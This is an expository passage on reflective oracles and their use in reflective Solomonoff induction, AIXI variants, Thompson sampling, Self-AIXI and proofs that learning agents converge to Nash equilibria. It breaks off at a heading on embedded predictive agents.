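Solomonoff induction cannot be one of its own hypotheses. It needs the next bit from every program, but some programs run forever without producing one, and only a halting oracle could identify them all. A halting oracle cannot determine whether machines that use it halt. Fallenstein and colleagues considered a weaker oracle, which returns a program's next bit if there is one and either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever without producing one. This also fails when programs can query the oracle, because a program can query it for its own next bit and output the opposite.

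With a reflective oracle, each hypothesis is a machine M that reads the bits so far, x, and outputs only the next one. A triple (M, x, p) now represents the question of whether M outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. Earlier versions of the oracle answered questions about whole strings of output. Fallenstein (2015), in *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, explains that single bits suffice because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it.

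Some of these machines still run forever, so the forecaster replaces each M with a machine N that always halts. N flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer to (M, x, 1/2). On tails, it uses the oracle's answer to the same query to move the threshold to 3/4 or 1/4, as in the binary search described earlier, and then flips again.

Suppose M always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle's answers along this search are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, which are the binary digits of 0.3. N returns the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability

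1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3.

If M sometimes runs forever, N divides the missing probability between the two outputs according to the oracle's answers. N's probabilities are the completion of M's. A completion never lowers the probability of either output, because the oracle can only reassign the probability that M runs forever.

To forecast the bit after x, the reflective version of Solomonoff induction draws a machine N according to the prior weights and accepts it with the probability that N would have produced x. If it rejects N, it draws again; otherwise it outputs N's next bit. This reproduces Bayes' rule. For example, suppose "always 1" and "fair coin" have equal weights and x is 111. The forecaster always accepts "always 1" when drawn and accepts "fair coin" with probability 1/8, so the accepted machine is "always 1" with probability 8/9.

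The forecaster is itself a machine that uses the oracle, so it can be part of the world it predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a machine with the oracle can produce. One such environment queries the oracle to find the bit to which the forecaster assigns the higher probability, then outputs the other bit.

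Suppose this contrary environment has a weight of 0.8, and the remaining hypotheses on average give the next bit a 0.9 chance of being 1. If the environment outputs 1 with probability y, the forecast is 0.8y + 0.18. If the forecast were above 1/2, y would be 0 and the forecast would be 0.18; if it were below 1/2, y would be 1 and the forecast would be 0.98. Both cases are contradictory, so the forecast must be exactly 1/2, which gives y = 0.4. The forecast is then 0.1 higher than the true probability, and this error shrinks as the other hypotheses lose weight or come to agree with the environment.

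Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of these, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, said that reflective oracles are not a complete solution to the problem of how a reasoner should predict a world it is part of. A comment on Fallenstein's post notes that the sampling method needs weights that a program can estimate to any desired precision. The usual weights 2^(−K) do not meet this requirement, because someone may always find a shorter program for the same environment, which raises its weight.

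### The reflective class

Leike and colleagues removed this limitation in 2016. They also proved that a machine with the oracle can choose the best actions as well, which the 2015 paper had not done. Their agents act in rounds, like AIXI. After each action, the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the action.

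The construction lists all probabilistic oracle machines T₁, T₂, … and treats each as an environment that reads the history and the latest action, then outputs the next percept bit by bit. It completes every machine with the same reflective oracle O. The completed probability is defined as the average endpoint of the binary search, which is the probability that N outputs 1. The resulting environments form the reflective class, which contains every computable environment, as well as environments in which other agents consult O.

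The next step is to show that a Bayesian mixture over the class is also in the class. The prior w gives each environment ν a positive weight, and only has to be lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach each weight from below without knowing how far it has to go. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in a history h, given the agent's actions. The mixture's probability for the next percept e is

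ξ(e | h) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h), where w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ̄(h).

ξ̄ is the completed version of ξ. A machine with the oracle can approach ξ from below, so it can output each bit with the probability ξ assigns and run forever with the remaining probability. O completes this machine as it does any other. ξ depends on ξ̄, but the definition isn't circular because ξ̄(h) concerns only rounds that have already happened.

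The completed mixture is also dominant, meaning that it gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any member of the class gives it. Completion never lowers a probability, so

ξ̄(he) = ξ̄(h) ξ̄(e | h) ≥ ξ̄(h) ξ(e | h) = Σ w(ν) ν(he) ≥ w(ν) ν(he).

This is the grain of truth inequality from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, with w(ν) in place of α. It follows that, whatever policy an agent uses, the difference between the value it expects from that policy and the policy's true value goes to zero with probability 1.

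### Computing the best reply

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected discounted reward under the mixture. To find one, a machine with the oracle first computes the value of each action. It looks ahead a fixed number of rounds, averages over the possible percepts and takes the better action at each point. Rewards beyond that horizon can change the result only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, rewards more than 44 rounds away are worth less than 1 per cent of the total. The machine can therefore compute each value to any precision by looking far enough ahead.

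This is not yet enough to choose an action, because if two actions have exactly the same value, a program that computes more digits until it finds a difference will never stop. Leike and colleagues therefore let the agent ask the oracle which action to take, as the one-round agents in the equilibrium theorem do. The agent now asks the oracle to compare the best values achievable after each action, given the history so far.

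For every lower semicomputable prior over the reflective class, a machine with the same oracle O computes a Bayes-optimal policy. When several such agents play a computable game, each one's environment consists of the rules and the other agents' policies. These are all machines that use O, so the environment is in the class. The best reply is also in the class, unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's example, where adding tit-for-tat to a small class meant that the best reply to the enlarged class lay outside it.

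Leike and colleagues also extend the 2015 equilibrium theorem from one-round games to games that go on forever. The agents still know the rules and one another's policies. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each policy is a best reply after every history, including those that never occur.

### Searching for a reflective oracle

The 2015 existence proof gives no way to find an oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues describe a program whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle. (Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, says that Fallenstein sketched the proof and he developed it.)

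The program begins by listing all possible questions as q₁, q₂, …. A k-partial oracle answers only the first k. For each, it gives a probability of returning 1, which must be a multiple of 2^(−k). There are three such oracles for k = 1, with answers 0, 1/2 and 1, 25 for k = 2, and 729 for k = 3.

To run a machine with a k-partial oracle, the program stops it after k steps, and also stops it if it asks a question beyond the first k. If the machine asks a listed question with answer v, it receives

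- 1 with probability v − 2^(−k),
- 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k),

and otherwise stops without output. (A negative number here counts as zero. The 2016 definition has half this margin, but the proof needs the full 2^(−k).) These rules can only lower the probability of each output, so the program underestimates both "outputs 1" and "outputs 0".

A k-partial oracle is partially reflective if these underestimates never contradict its answers. For each of the first k questions (T, x, p), its answer must be 1 if T already outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if T already outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. The program can check this in finite time because it runs only k machines, each for at most k steps.

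A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if no earlier answer changes by more than 2^(−(k+1)). The extensions form a tree with three roots, and every partial oracle has finitely many extensions. The program starts from one of the roots and repeatedly moves to a partially reflective extension. If there is none, it goes back and tries another branch.

The liar machine can force the search to backtrack. Suppose q₁ is the query whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/3, and the machine takes five steps to run. A true reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3. Up to k = 4, the machine never finishes, so any answer passes the check. At k = 5, the only multiples of 1/32 that pass are 21/32 and 22/32. If the program started from the answer 0, it can have moved up by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 15/32, so it has to return to the start and try 1/2 or 1.

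The search tree has an infinite branch. A reflective oracle exists by the 2015 theorem, and rounding its first k answers to the nearest multiples of 2^(−k) gives a partially reflective oracle for each k, each extending the one before. A dead end is a part of the tree with no infinite branch, and because the tree has finite branching, a dead end contains only finitely many partial oracles. The program therefore eventually leaves every dead end, and its choice at each level changes only finitely often.

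The final choices converge to an oracle O. As k grows, the step limit rises, more questions have answers and the margin shrinks, so the underestimates rise to the true probabilities under O. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p, its underestimate exceeds p from some k onwards. The check then forces the answer 1 at every later level, so O answers 1. The same argument works for 0, so O is reflective.

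O is limit-computable, but someone running the program cannot tell when an answer is nearly right. Once the branch up to level k is final, the program's answers are within 2^(−k) of the correct ones, but a branch may pass every check for a very long time and still turn out to be a dead end. Leike and colleagues compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time to get a provisional answer. The policies that use O are limit-computable in the same sense. An agent that stops the search to make a move has no guarantee that the move is close to optimal, however long it has waited.

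This is still better than the original AIXI's position. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within ε of optimal is.

### Why a reflective oracle cannot decide halting

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can use one to determine which programs halt in a way that works with every reflective oracle.

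Suppose there were such a machine T, which outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 when a given program halts and below 1/2 when it doesn't. Let O be the limit-computable oracle. A machine could then decide whether any program halts by asking O whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, since O's answer would be definite and correct.

Such a machine can also find out when the search for O has nearly settled. It runs the search for a while and notes the current guess for one of O's answers. Another program would continue the search and halt if that guess ever moved by more than 1/3, and the machine checks whether this program halts. If it doesn't, the guess is within 1/3 of the correct value. If it does, the machine runs the search for longer and tries again.

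Let T′ be a machine that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that O returns 1 when asked (T′, 1/2). T′ outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. T′ is deterministic, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. If the probability is 1, O must return 1, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and T′ outputs 0. If the probability is 0, O must return 0, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and T′ outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so T′ cannot exist.

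The ordinary liar machine causes no contradiction because it receives one random answer and has no access to the probability of that answer, which T′ would compute. The same argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable, since if one were, T′ could calculate its answer directly.

The theorem allows for some reflective oracles that reveal this information. According to Wyeth and colleagues, any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, including a distribution that lists which programs halt.

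### When a grain of truth is not enough

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules and their own payoffs. An agent that also has to learn the game can stay far from equilibrium forever, even if its prior gives positive weight to the truth. It learns the value of its current policy, but it can learn the value of another policy only by trying it, which it may never do because the risk seems too great.

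Leike and colleagues show this in repeated Matching Pennies. The first player, who wants to match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either player could win every round against the other's current strategy, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads in step with the first.

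Neither player changes, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives a high weight to environments where any departure from the present routine leads to zero reward for ever. Suppose the second player assigns probability 0.9 to a world that matches what it actually sees as long as it plays heads, but gives no further reward once it plays tails. On a scale where winning every round is worth 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9, staying with heads is worth at least 0.27 at every point. Playing tails is worth at most 0.1, since it can earn reward only if that world is not the real one, so the player keeps playing heads. Both worlds predict the same results for heads, so further rounds never change their relative weights.

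The prior in this example is strange but allowed, because the only requirement is that every environment in the class have positive weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already found that an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine, which determines AIXI's prior, can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Excluding such priors would require a reason to call a cautious belief unreasonable when some real mistakes are irreversible. A player who knows the game is Matching Pennies has no reason to fear permanent punishment, because the rules contain none.

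### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied a policy that explores more. A Thompson sampler draws one environment from its posterior, acts for a stretch of time as if it were the true one, then draws again. Each stretch is long enough to cover all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discounted reward, and εₜ shrinks to zero over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and εₜ = 0.01, a stretch is 44 rounds.

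In the example, a sampler in the second player's position would draw the threatening world nine times in ten and play heads. Eventually it would draw a world without the threat and try tails. The threatened punishment would not follow, so the threatening world would immediately lose all its weight. The Bayes-optimal player never tries tails, because heads always has the higher expected payoff.

Leike and colleagues proved that in any environment μ from a countable class, the expected difference between the best possible value and the sampler's value goes to zero.

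1. The posterior weights converge, and the true environment μ keeps a positive weight. After enough time, nearly all the weight is on a finite set of environments that keep at least some weight w.

2. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, environments that keep their weight must come to agree with μ about what will happen under the policy the agent is using.

3. The sampler keeps drawing each of these environments. It follows the optimal policy for any one of them across two successive stretches with probability at least w². If μ and another environment ρ disagreed by an amount D about the results of that policy, they would disagree by at least w²D about the sampler's own future. The second disagreement goes to zero, so D does too.

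4. μ and ρ therefore agree, to within some small number b, on the value of each other's optimal policies. Write V(μ, ρ) for the value in μ of the policy that is optimal for ρ. Then

V(μ, μ) ≤ V(ρ, μ) + b ≤ V(ρ, ρ) + b ≤ V(μ, ρ) + 2b.

The middle step holds because no policy does better in ρ than the optimal policy for ρ. Acting on a draw of ρ therefore loses at most 2b of value in the true environment.

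The proof gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think rates are probably impossible for classes this large. The sampler may also perform badly for a stretch at any time, although this becomes ever less likely.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem compares the sampler with the best it can still do from its current position. If tails really had led to zero reward forever, the sampler would have tried it at some point and lost all future reward. It would then count as optimal, since no policy could do better afterwards. To bound total losses, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

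### Convergence in unknown games

The main theorem of the 2016 paper on the grain of truth is about n agents playing a game, where the game and all the agents' policies are computable with the same reflective oracle. Each agent sees only its own actions and percepts, and may not know the rules or even that there are other agents. If each policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, the property just proved for Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is an ε-best response to the others tends to 1.

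In the proof, the game and the other agents' policies together form a single environment for agent i. This environment is in the reflective class because all its parts use the same oracle. Let Dₜ be the difference in round t between the best value available to agent i and the value of its policy. Since the policy is asymptotically optimal, the expected value of Dₜ goes to zero. The probability that Dₜ is at least ε is at most that expected value divided by ε, so it also goes to zero. Because there are finitely many agents, the probability that they all play ε-best responses at once, and so form an ε-Nash equilibrium, tends to 1.

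Thompson samplers over the reflective class meet the conditions. A machine with the oracle can compute their posterior weights and the optimal policy for each environment, so their policies are part of environments in the class. The samplers can have different discount factors and draw new hypotheses at different times. With the limit-computable oracle, their policies are limit-computable too.

In Matching Pennies, flipping a fair coin wins half the time against anyone, so a player within ε of a best response expects a value of at least 1/2 − ε. The two players' values add up to 1, so if both are within ε of a best response, neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε. Leike concludes in his thesis that both will play close to randomly most of the time, since each could exploit a pattern in the other's play.

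The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma need not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Unlike the equilibrium for agents who know the game, the theorem's equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because these agents, like Kalai and Lehrer's players, can stay wrong about moves that nobody makes.

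### What the 2016 paper claimed

Leike and colleagues called their result "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". The reflective class contains its own best replies, and it is far larger than the families of grim-trigger strategies previously known to have this property. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), an Oxford research centre that Leike had joined by then, announced that the paper resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory. It added that the agents converge to equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". That claim is harder to accept, because all the agents have to share one oracle.

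The grain of truth problem concerns Bayes-optimal policies, but the theorem on convergence in unknown games is about Thompson samplers, which give up some expected reward under their own beliefs to explore. For Bayesian players who know the game, Leike and colleagues said that convergence followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but this step had a gap that was not closed until 2025.

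## The 2025 proof for Bayesian players and how it avoids the impossibility results

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about Bayesian players who know the game. In 2016, Leike and colleagues applied it without proving that their agents met its conditions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, wrote in 2025 that the earlier paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2025 paper adds the missing definitions and a proof.

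### What was missing

The main omission was a class of policies. The 2016 mixture covers environments, and each environment combines the rules of the game with all the other players. Kalai and Lehrer's players already know the rules, and they hold a separate belief about each opponent. The difference matters when there are three or more players. An environment can make two opponents play the result of the same coin flip, so that their random moves always match. The moves of opponents who randomise independently cannot always match, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires beliefs that treat opponents as independent.

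Leike and colleagues also stated that every agent has to know that the others are Bayesian, but the theorem requires only that a player's beliefs not rule out anything the others actually do, whatever their reasons.

Wyeth and colleagues define the property they need in two parts. A class of policies has a grain of truth for a game if, for every player and every choice of the other players' policies from the class,

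- the player's beliefs rule out nothing that can happen, and
- some Bayes-optimal policy for those beliefs is in the class.

The class does not have to contain every Bayes-optimal policy, which is how the proof avoids Nachbar's theorem. For players who don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues strengthen the first condition to require that the players' beliefs give positive weight to the true environment.

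### One cutoff for each output

The 2016 definition of a reflective oracle left much open about how the oracle treats machines that might never halt. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. For thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, the oracle may answer in any way, for instance by flipping a fair coin each time. A binary search for the machine's completed probability can then end anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Leike and colleagues therefore used the average endpoint, which is 0.5 when the oracle flips a fair coin.

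Wyeth and colleagues return to the kind of oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues built in their existence proof, and call it a step reflective oracle. As the threshold rises, the oracle's answer changes from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff, and it can be random only at that cutoff. If the cutoff for this machine is 0.42, every search converges to 0.42.

The 2015 and 2016 definitions allowed only the outputs 0 and 1. The new definition covers any finite set of outputs. For every machine T and input x, each output a must have a cutoff q(a) such that:

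- q(a) is at least the probability that T outputs a on input x;
- the cutoffs of all the outputs sum to 1;
- when a machine asks whether T outputs a with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 if p < q(a) and 0 if p > q(a).

With two outputs, the second condition holds automatically, because the completed probability of 0 is one minus that of 1. With three outputs, as in rock-paper-scissors, it can fail if the oracle treats each output of a machine that never halts separately. The oracle might then use a cutoff of 0.9 for each of rock, paper and scissors, and no policy has those probabilities because they sum to more than 1.

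Players may also have different sets of actions, and environments produce percepts, not actions. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all the symbols and assign each symbol a type. The cutoffs must sum to 1 within each type, and an output of the wrong type counts as no output. A separate oracle for each set of symbols would not work, because a machine that selects one player's actions may query an oracle about a machine that selects another's, so the oracles would have to answer queries about each other.

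These changes affect two earlier proofs. In the existence proof, eval(M) was a single number between 0 and 1, and it is now a list of probabilities, one for each output, that sum to 1. The set of such lists is still convex and compact, so the fixed-point theorem applies as before.

The program that searches for a limit-computable oracle needs extra checks. For each machine, input and output, the answer must never change from 0 back to 1 as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have a random answer. For each output, the program also finds the lowest threshold with answer 0 and the highest with answer 1. Over all outputs, the thresholds with answer 0 must sum to at least 1, and those with answer 1 to at most 1. As the program covers more questions, both thresholds converge to the cutoff where the answer changes from 1 to 0, so the cutoffs sum to exactly 1.

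Larger sets of outputs mostly make the theory tidier, since one can also encode every action in bits, as the 2016 paper implicitly did. The types matter more when players don't know the game, because the same oracle then has to complete both policies and environments. Otherwise, no program could list all the environments in the class.

### A machine that consults its own completed probabilities

The class of policies consists of every policy that a machine can compute with the oracle O. Listing all probabilistic oracle machines and completing each with O gives the same class. A Bayesian player needs a prior over this class whose forecasts are computable with O, because otherwise the player's best reply might lie outside the class.

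Give each policy π a positive weight w(π), which a program can approach from below. Write π(h) for the probability that π gives to the player's own actions in a history h, given the percepts, and let

M(h) = Σ w(π) π(h).

If the weights sum to exactly 1, a program can also bound each weight from above, by subtracting lower bounds on the others from 1. A machine with the oracle can then estimate M to any precision and sample actions from it. But the usual weights 2^(−K) sum to an unknown number below 1, so the machine can only approach M from below. The forecast for action a after history h is M(ha)/M(h), where ha is h followed by a. As the machine's estimate of the denominator rises, its estimate of the fraction falls, so it never has a reliable lower bound on the forecast.

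Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that has its own program text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Let ζ be the policy that results when the oracle completes Q. After history h, Q outputs a with probability

Q(a | h) = M(ha) / ζ(h).

Q can estimate ζ(h) to any precision by binary search, asking the oracle about Q's own text, so it can approach the whole fraction from below. To produce an action with this probability, Q treats its coin flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. As its lower bounds rise, Q divides more of the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, each labelled with an action, and it stops when the point falls inside one. If the point lies outside all the intervals, Q runs forever, and the oracle's completion assigns the missing probability.

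As with the 2016 mixture, the definition isn't circular, because Q uses ζ only for actions the player has already taken. Q also avoids an endless simulation, because it sends its own code to the oracle instead of running itself.

Suppose the prior contained only two policies, "always heads" and "flip a fair coin", each with weight 0.4. In the first round, Q outputs heads with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and tails with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.2. If the oracle splits the missing 0.2 equally, ζ plays heads with probability 0.7. If the first round is heads, M gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 to two heads in a row and 0.1 to heads followed by tails. In the second round, Q therefore outputs heads with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and tails with probability 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. No matter how the oracle assigns the remaining probability, ζ plays two heads in a row with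 probability at least 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, the weight M gives them.

The general proof follows the 2016 inequality for environments:

ζ(ha) = ζ(h) ζ(a | h) ≥ ζ(h) Q(a | h) = M(ha) ≥ w(π) π(ha)

for every policy π in the class. This makes ζ a dominant mixture. The inequality also shows that Q is a legitimate machine, because its output probabilities after h sum to M(h)/ζ(h), which is at most 1. The division is always possible, since the class contains a policy that gives every sequence of actions positive probability.

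ζ is not exactly a weighted average of the policies, because the oracle decides where the missing probability goes. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only dominance, so this does no harm.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same construction to predict sequences of bits, and adds a detail about the weights. Infinitely many programs produce the same policy, so a machine that simply added up programs would count some policies many times. It can avoid this by never including two programs in the sum together until it has found a string to which they give different probabilities. Kusum also explains why an oracle with definite answers would not work. No such oracle is enough to compute the forecasts of the corresponding best predictor. A stronger oracle can compute them, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and it cannot compute the forecasts of the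 best predictor for that larger class.

The construction does not help Thompson samplers, which need the weights themselves to draw a hypothesis. If the weights sum to less than 1, the draw can fail, and if each weight is completed separately, the results might not sum to 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore restrict their proof that Thompson sampling is computable with the oracle to priors whose weights sum to 1, which excludes 2^(−K).

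### Equilibrium among players who know each other's programs

Wyeth and colleagues also give a fuller proof of the 2016 theorem that players who know one another's programs can use the oracle to reach a subgame perfect equilibrium. The theorem covers any game, including infinitely long ones, whose percept probabilities a program can approximate from below.

The first step constructs the environment that player i faces. To find the probability of i's next percept, a machine averages over everything the other players might have done and seen so far. The probability of each full history is a product of the game's probabilities and the players' action probabilities, including i's. The factors for i's actions are the same in every history that looks the same to i, so they cancel when the machine divides by the probability of what i has seen. The environment therefore doesn't depend on i's policy,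 so a best reply to it is well defined.

Next, a machine turns a program for this environment into a program for a best reply. As in 2016, the second program queries the oracle to find which action has the higher value.

Together, these steps turn programs for the game and all the policies into a program for player i's best reply. The recursion theorem then yields programs P₁, …, Pₙ such that each Pᵢ plays a best reply to the others. Each Pᵢ halts after a few oracle queries. Even the machine that compares the values of actions only queries the oracle about the other players' programs and never runs them.

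Each Pᵢ makes the comparison after every history, including those that never occur, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect. It is also limit-computable if the oracle is.

### Convergence for Bayesian players

The main theorem has the same setting as Kalai and Lehrer's, with computable payoffs. Each player models each opponent independently as ζ and plays a best reply to this belief.

Since ζ is computable with the oracle, so is the environment that a player expects. By the argument in the equilibrium proof, the oracle also computes a best reply to it. The policy πⱼ that player j actually uses is therefore in the class, and ζ gives every sequence of j's actions at least w(πⱼ) times its true probability. Player i knows its own policy, so for any history h the true probability μ(h) and the probability μᵢ(h) that i expects satisfy

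μᵢ(h) ≥ α μ(h),

where α is the product of the weights w(πⱼ) of the other players' policies. This is a grain of truth in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. By their theorem, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play stays within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The earlier bound on forecast errors also applies here. With two players and weights of 2^(−K), an opponent whose policy takes 1,000 bits to describe has weight 2^(−1000), so the total expected error is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. A player can therefore expect at most about 34,700 rounds in which its forecast is wrong by ten percentage points or more.

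Unlike the convergence theorem for Thompson samplers, this result needs no deliberate exploration. Each player maximises expected reward under their own beliefs. In Matching Pennies, sufficiently impatient players end up choosing heads about half the time, although a Bayesian player always has an optimal deterministic policy.

The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round. As in Foster and Young's argument, accurate forecasts rule out a strict preference, so both players must be indifferent in every round, with forecasts of exactly 1/2. The oracle keeps them indifferent by adjusting how they randomise, as it did for the contrary environment in the earlier example.

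### Why Nachbar's theorem does not apply

Nachbar showed that four properties of a class of policies cannot all hold in games such as Matching Pennies. The reflective class has three of them. Players with the prior ζ learn to predict any policy in the class, because ζ is dominant. The class is cautious and symmetric, because a machine with the oracle can relabel another machine's moves. It is consistent, because it contains best replies to its own priors. So the class must lack the fourth property, purity, which requires that for every policy that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic version that takes only actions the original might take.

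Wyeth and colleagues give a policy, D, for which no such deterministic version exists. Let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all the machines. In round t, D queries the oracle on whether Tₜ would play heads with probability above 1/2 after the history so far. D plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

Any deterministic policy in the class is the completion of some machine Tₜ. In round t, the oracle's answer about that machine is certain, so D is certain to play the opposite action. The deterministic policy therefore chooses an action in round t that D never takes, and cannot be a pure version of D. (D is also on the list. In the round that has D's own number, D is a liar machine and must play heads with probability exactly 1/2.)

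This is a variant of Nachbar's evil twin in which one policy opposes every deterministic policy in the class, each in a different round. An ordinary program has a pure version that estimates the program's action probabilities and picks a likely action. This method fails here because the estimates come from the oracle's answers, which may be random. If D plays heads with probability exactly 1/2, a search that starts at 1/2 may place the probability just below 1/2 in one run and just above it in the next, so a program that chooses its action from this estimate is also random.

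Nachbar's original evil twins still exist in the reflective class, and they still prevent deterministic policies in the class from being near-best replies in Matching Pennies. The class does contain near-best replies, but they all randomise. Deterministic best replies, such as one that always plays heads when the two actions are equally good, exist only outside the class. To follow that rule, a machine would have to recognise exact ties, which it cannot do in general, even with the oracle.

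Avoiding the impossibility results in this way requires restricting how players break ties. A player who is exactly indifferent expects to lose nothing by always playing heads. If it did, its policy would no longer be in the class, its opponent's prior might exclude what it does, and the convergence theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore holds only for Bayesian players who let a shared oracle break their ties. Nachbar did not rule out this approach, but it is open to the old objection that an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in the right way, and the 2025 proof does not provide one.

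### Random payoffs

Foster and Young add a small random real number to each payoff before play begins, and prove that for almost every draw at least one player never learns to predict the other. Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this result does not contradict their own theorem.

Their first reason is that the reflective class is countable, so the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. There are only countably many programs, so the computable payoffs are countable too, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The games that the 2025 theorem covers therefore have probability zero under Foster and Young's assumptions, so the two theorems apply to different games.

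The second reason is that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle can influence the forecasts enough to make the values of the two actions exactly equal. It has this influence because ζ includes policies from machines that sometimes run forever, and the oracle determines how to complete them. In Foster and Young's argument, by contrast, an independently chosen prior has no chance of producing exactly the forecast that makes a player indifferent.

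This explains how exact ties can occur when payoffs are computable, but it does not extend the convergence theorem to random payoffs. Foster and Young's theorem covers every prior, including ζ once the oracle and the weights are fixed. If two players with this prior had payoffs that included small enough random amounts from a continuous distribution, then for almost every draw at least one player would fail to learn.

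Choosing the oracle after the payoffs would not fit Foster and Young's model, in which players form their beliefs without information about each other's private payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues note that we may set the oracle's answers about a machine that never halts however we like, and still extend them to a complete reflective oracle. We could therefore store the digits of any two players' payoffs in the oracle, and machines that use the oracle could then compute those payoffs. But the players' priors depend on the oracle, so each player's beliefs would depend on the other's payoffs.

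A better defence is that real payoffs have finitely many digits. If we round Foster and Young's random amounts to 1,000 decimal places, every possible payoff is computable and the convergence theorem applies to all of them. But the guarantee weakens as we keep more digits, because the bound on total forecast error grows without limit. Most numbers with 1,000 random digits take about 3,300 bits to describe. If an opponent's policy depends on one such number, the bound rises by about 2,300, which is enough to allow about 115,000 more rounds in which the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points. For most real numbers with infinitely many digits, there is no bound.

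This way of avoiding the impossibility result therefore drops Foster and Young's central assumption, that a player's uncertainty about the other's payoffs covers a continuous range. That seems a smaller loss than the restriction on breaking ties, since describing a real game doesn't require infinitely precise payoffs. Judging by the bound, though, learning may take so long that the players would see little difference whether or not the range is continuous.

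### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the dominant mixture to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step, which requires a search through all possible plans. Self-AIXI instead uses one mixture, ξ, to predict the environment and another, ζ, to predict its own later actions. It optimises only its present action, choosing the one with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

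Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now, or wait for a reward of 1 that it will receive only if it makes the right choice tomorrow. AIXI waits, because it assumes that it will choose correctly. If Self-AIXI thinks it has only an even chance of choosing correctly, it values waiting at 0.5 and takes the 0.6.

Catt and colleagues wanted to show that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI as it learns about itself. Their argument assumes that the class of policies covered by ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, but they did not construct such a class. The reflective class meets this condition because Self-AIXI's policy is computable with a typed oracle. A machine with the oracle can estimate both ζ and ξ, calculate the value of each present action and query the oracle to find which is higher.

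Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the 2023 paper that fails to update the agent's forecasts on the action it is considering. The update treats an action as evidence about what the agent will do later. Without it, Self-AIXI would be a kind of causal decision theorist at each step, which they think Catt and colleagues did not intend. The convergence argument still relies on a further technical condition about how the agent behaves after actions it would not normally take, and nobody has proved that this condition holds for any combination of policy and environment classes, including the reflective ones.

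## Agents that also predict themselves, and a second kind of oracle, 2025

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own cooperation teaches it nothing about other agents' policies, only about its own. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Google, removed this separation. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict, so an agent's choice can be evidence about similar agents.

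### One prior for the agent and its world

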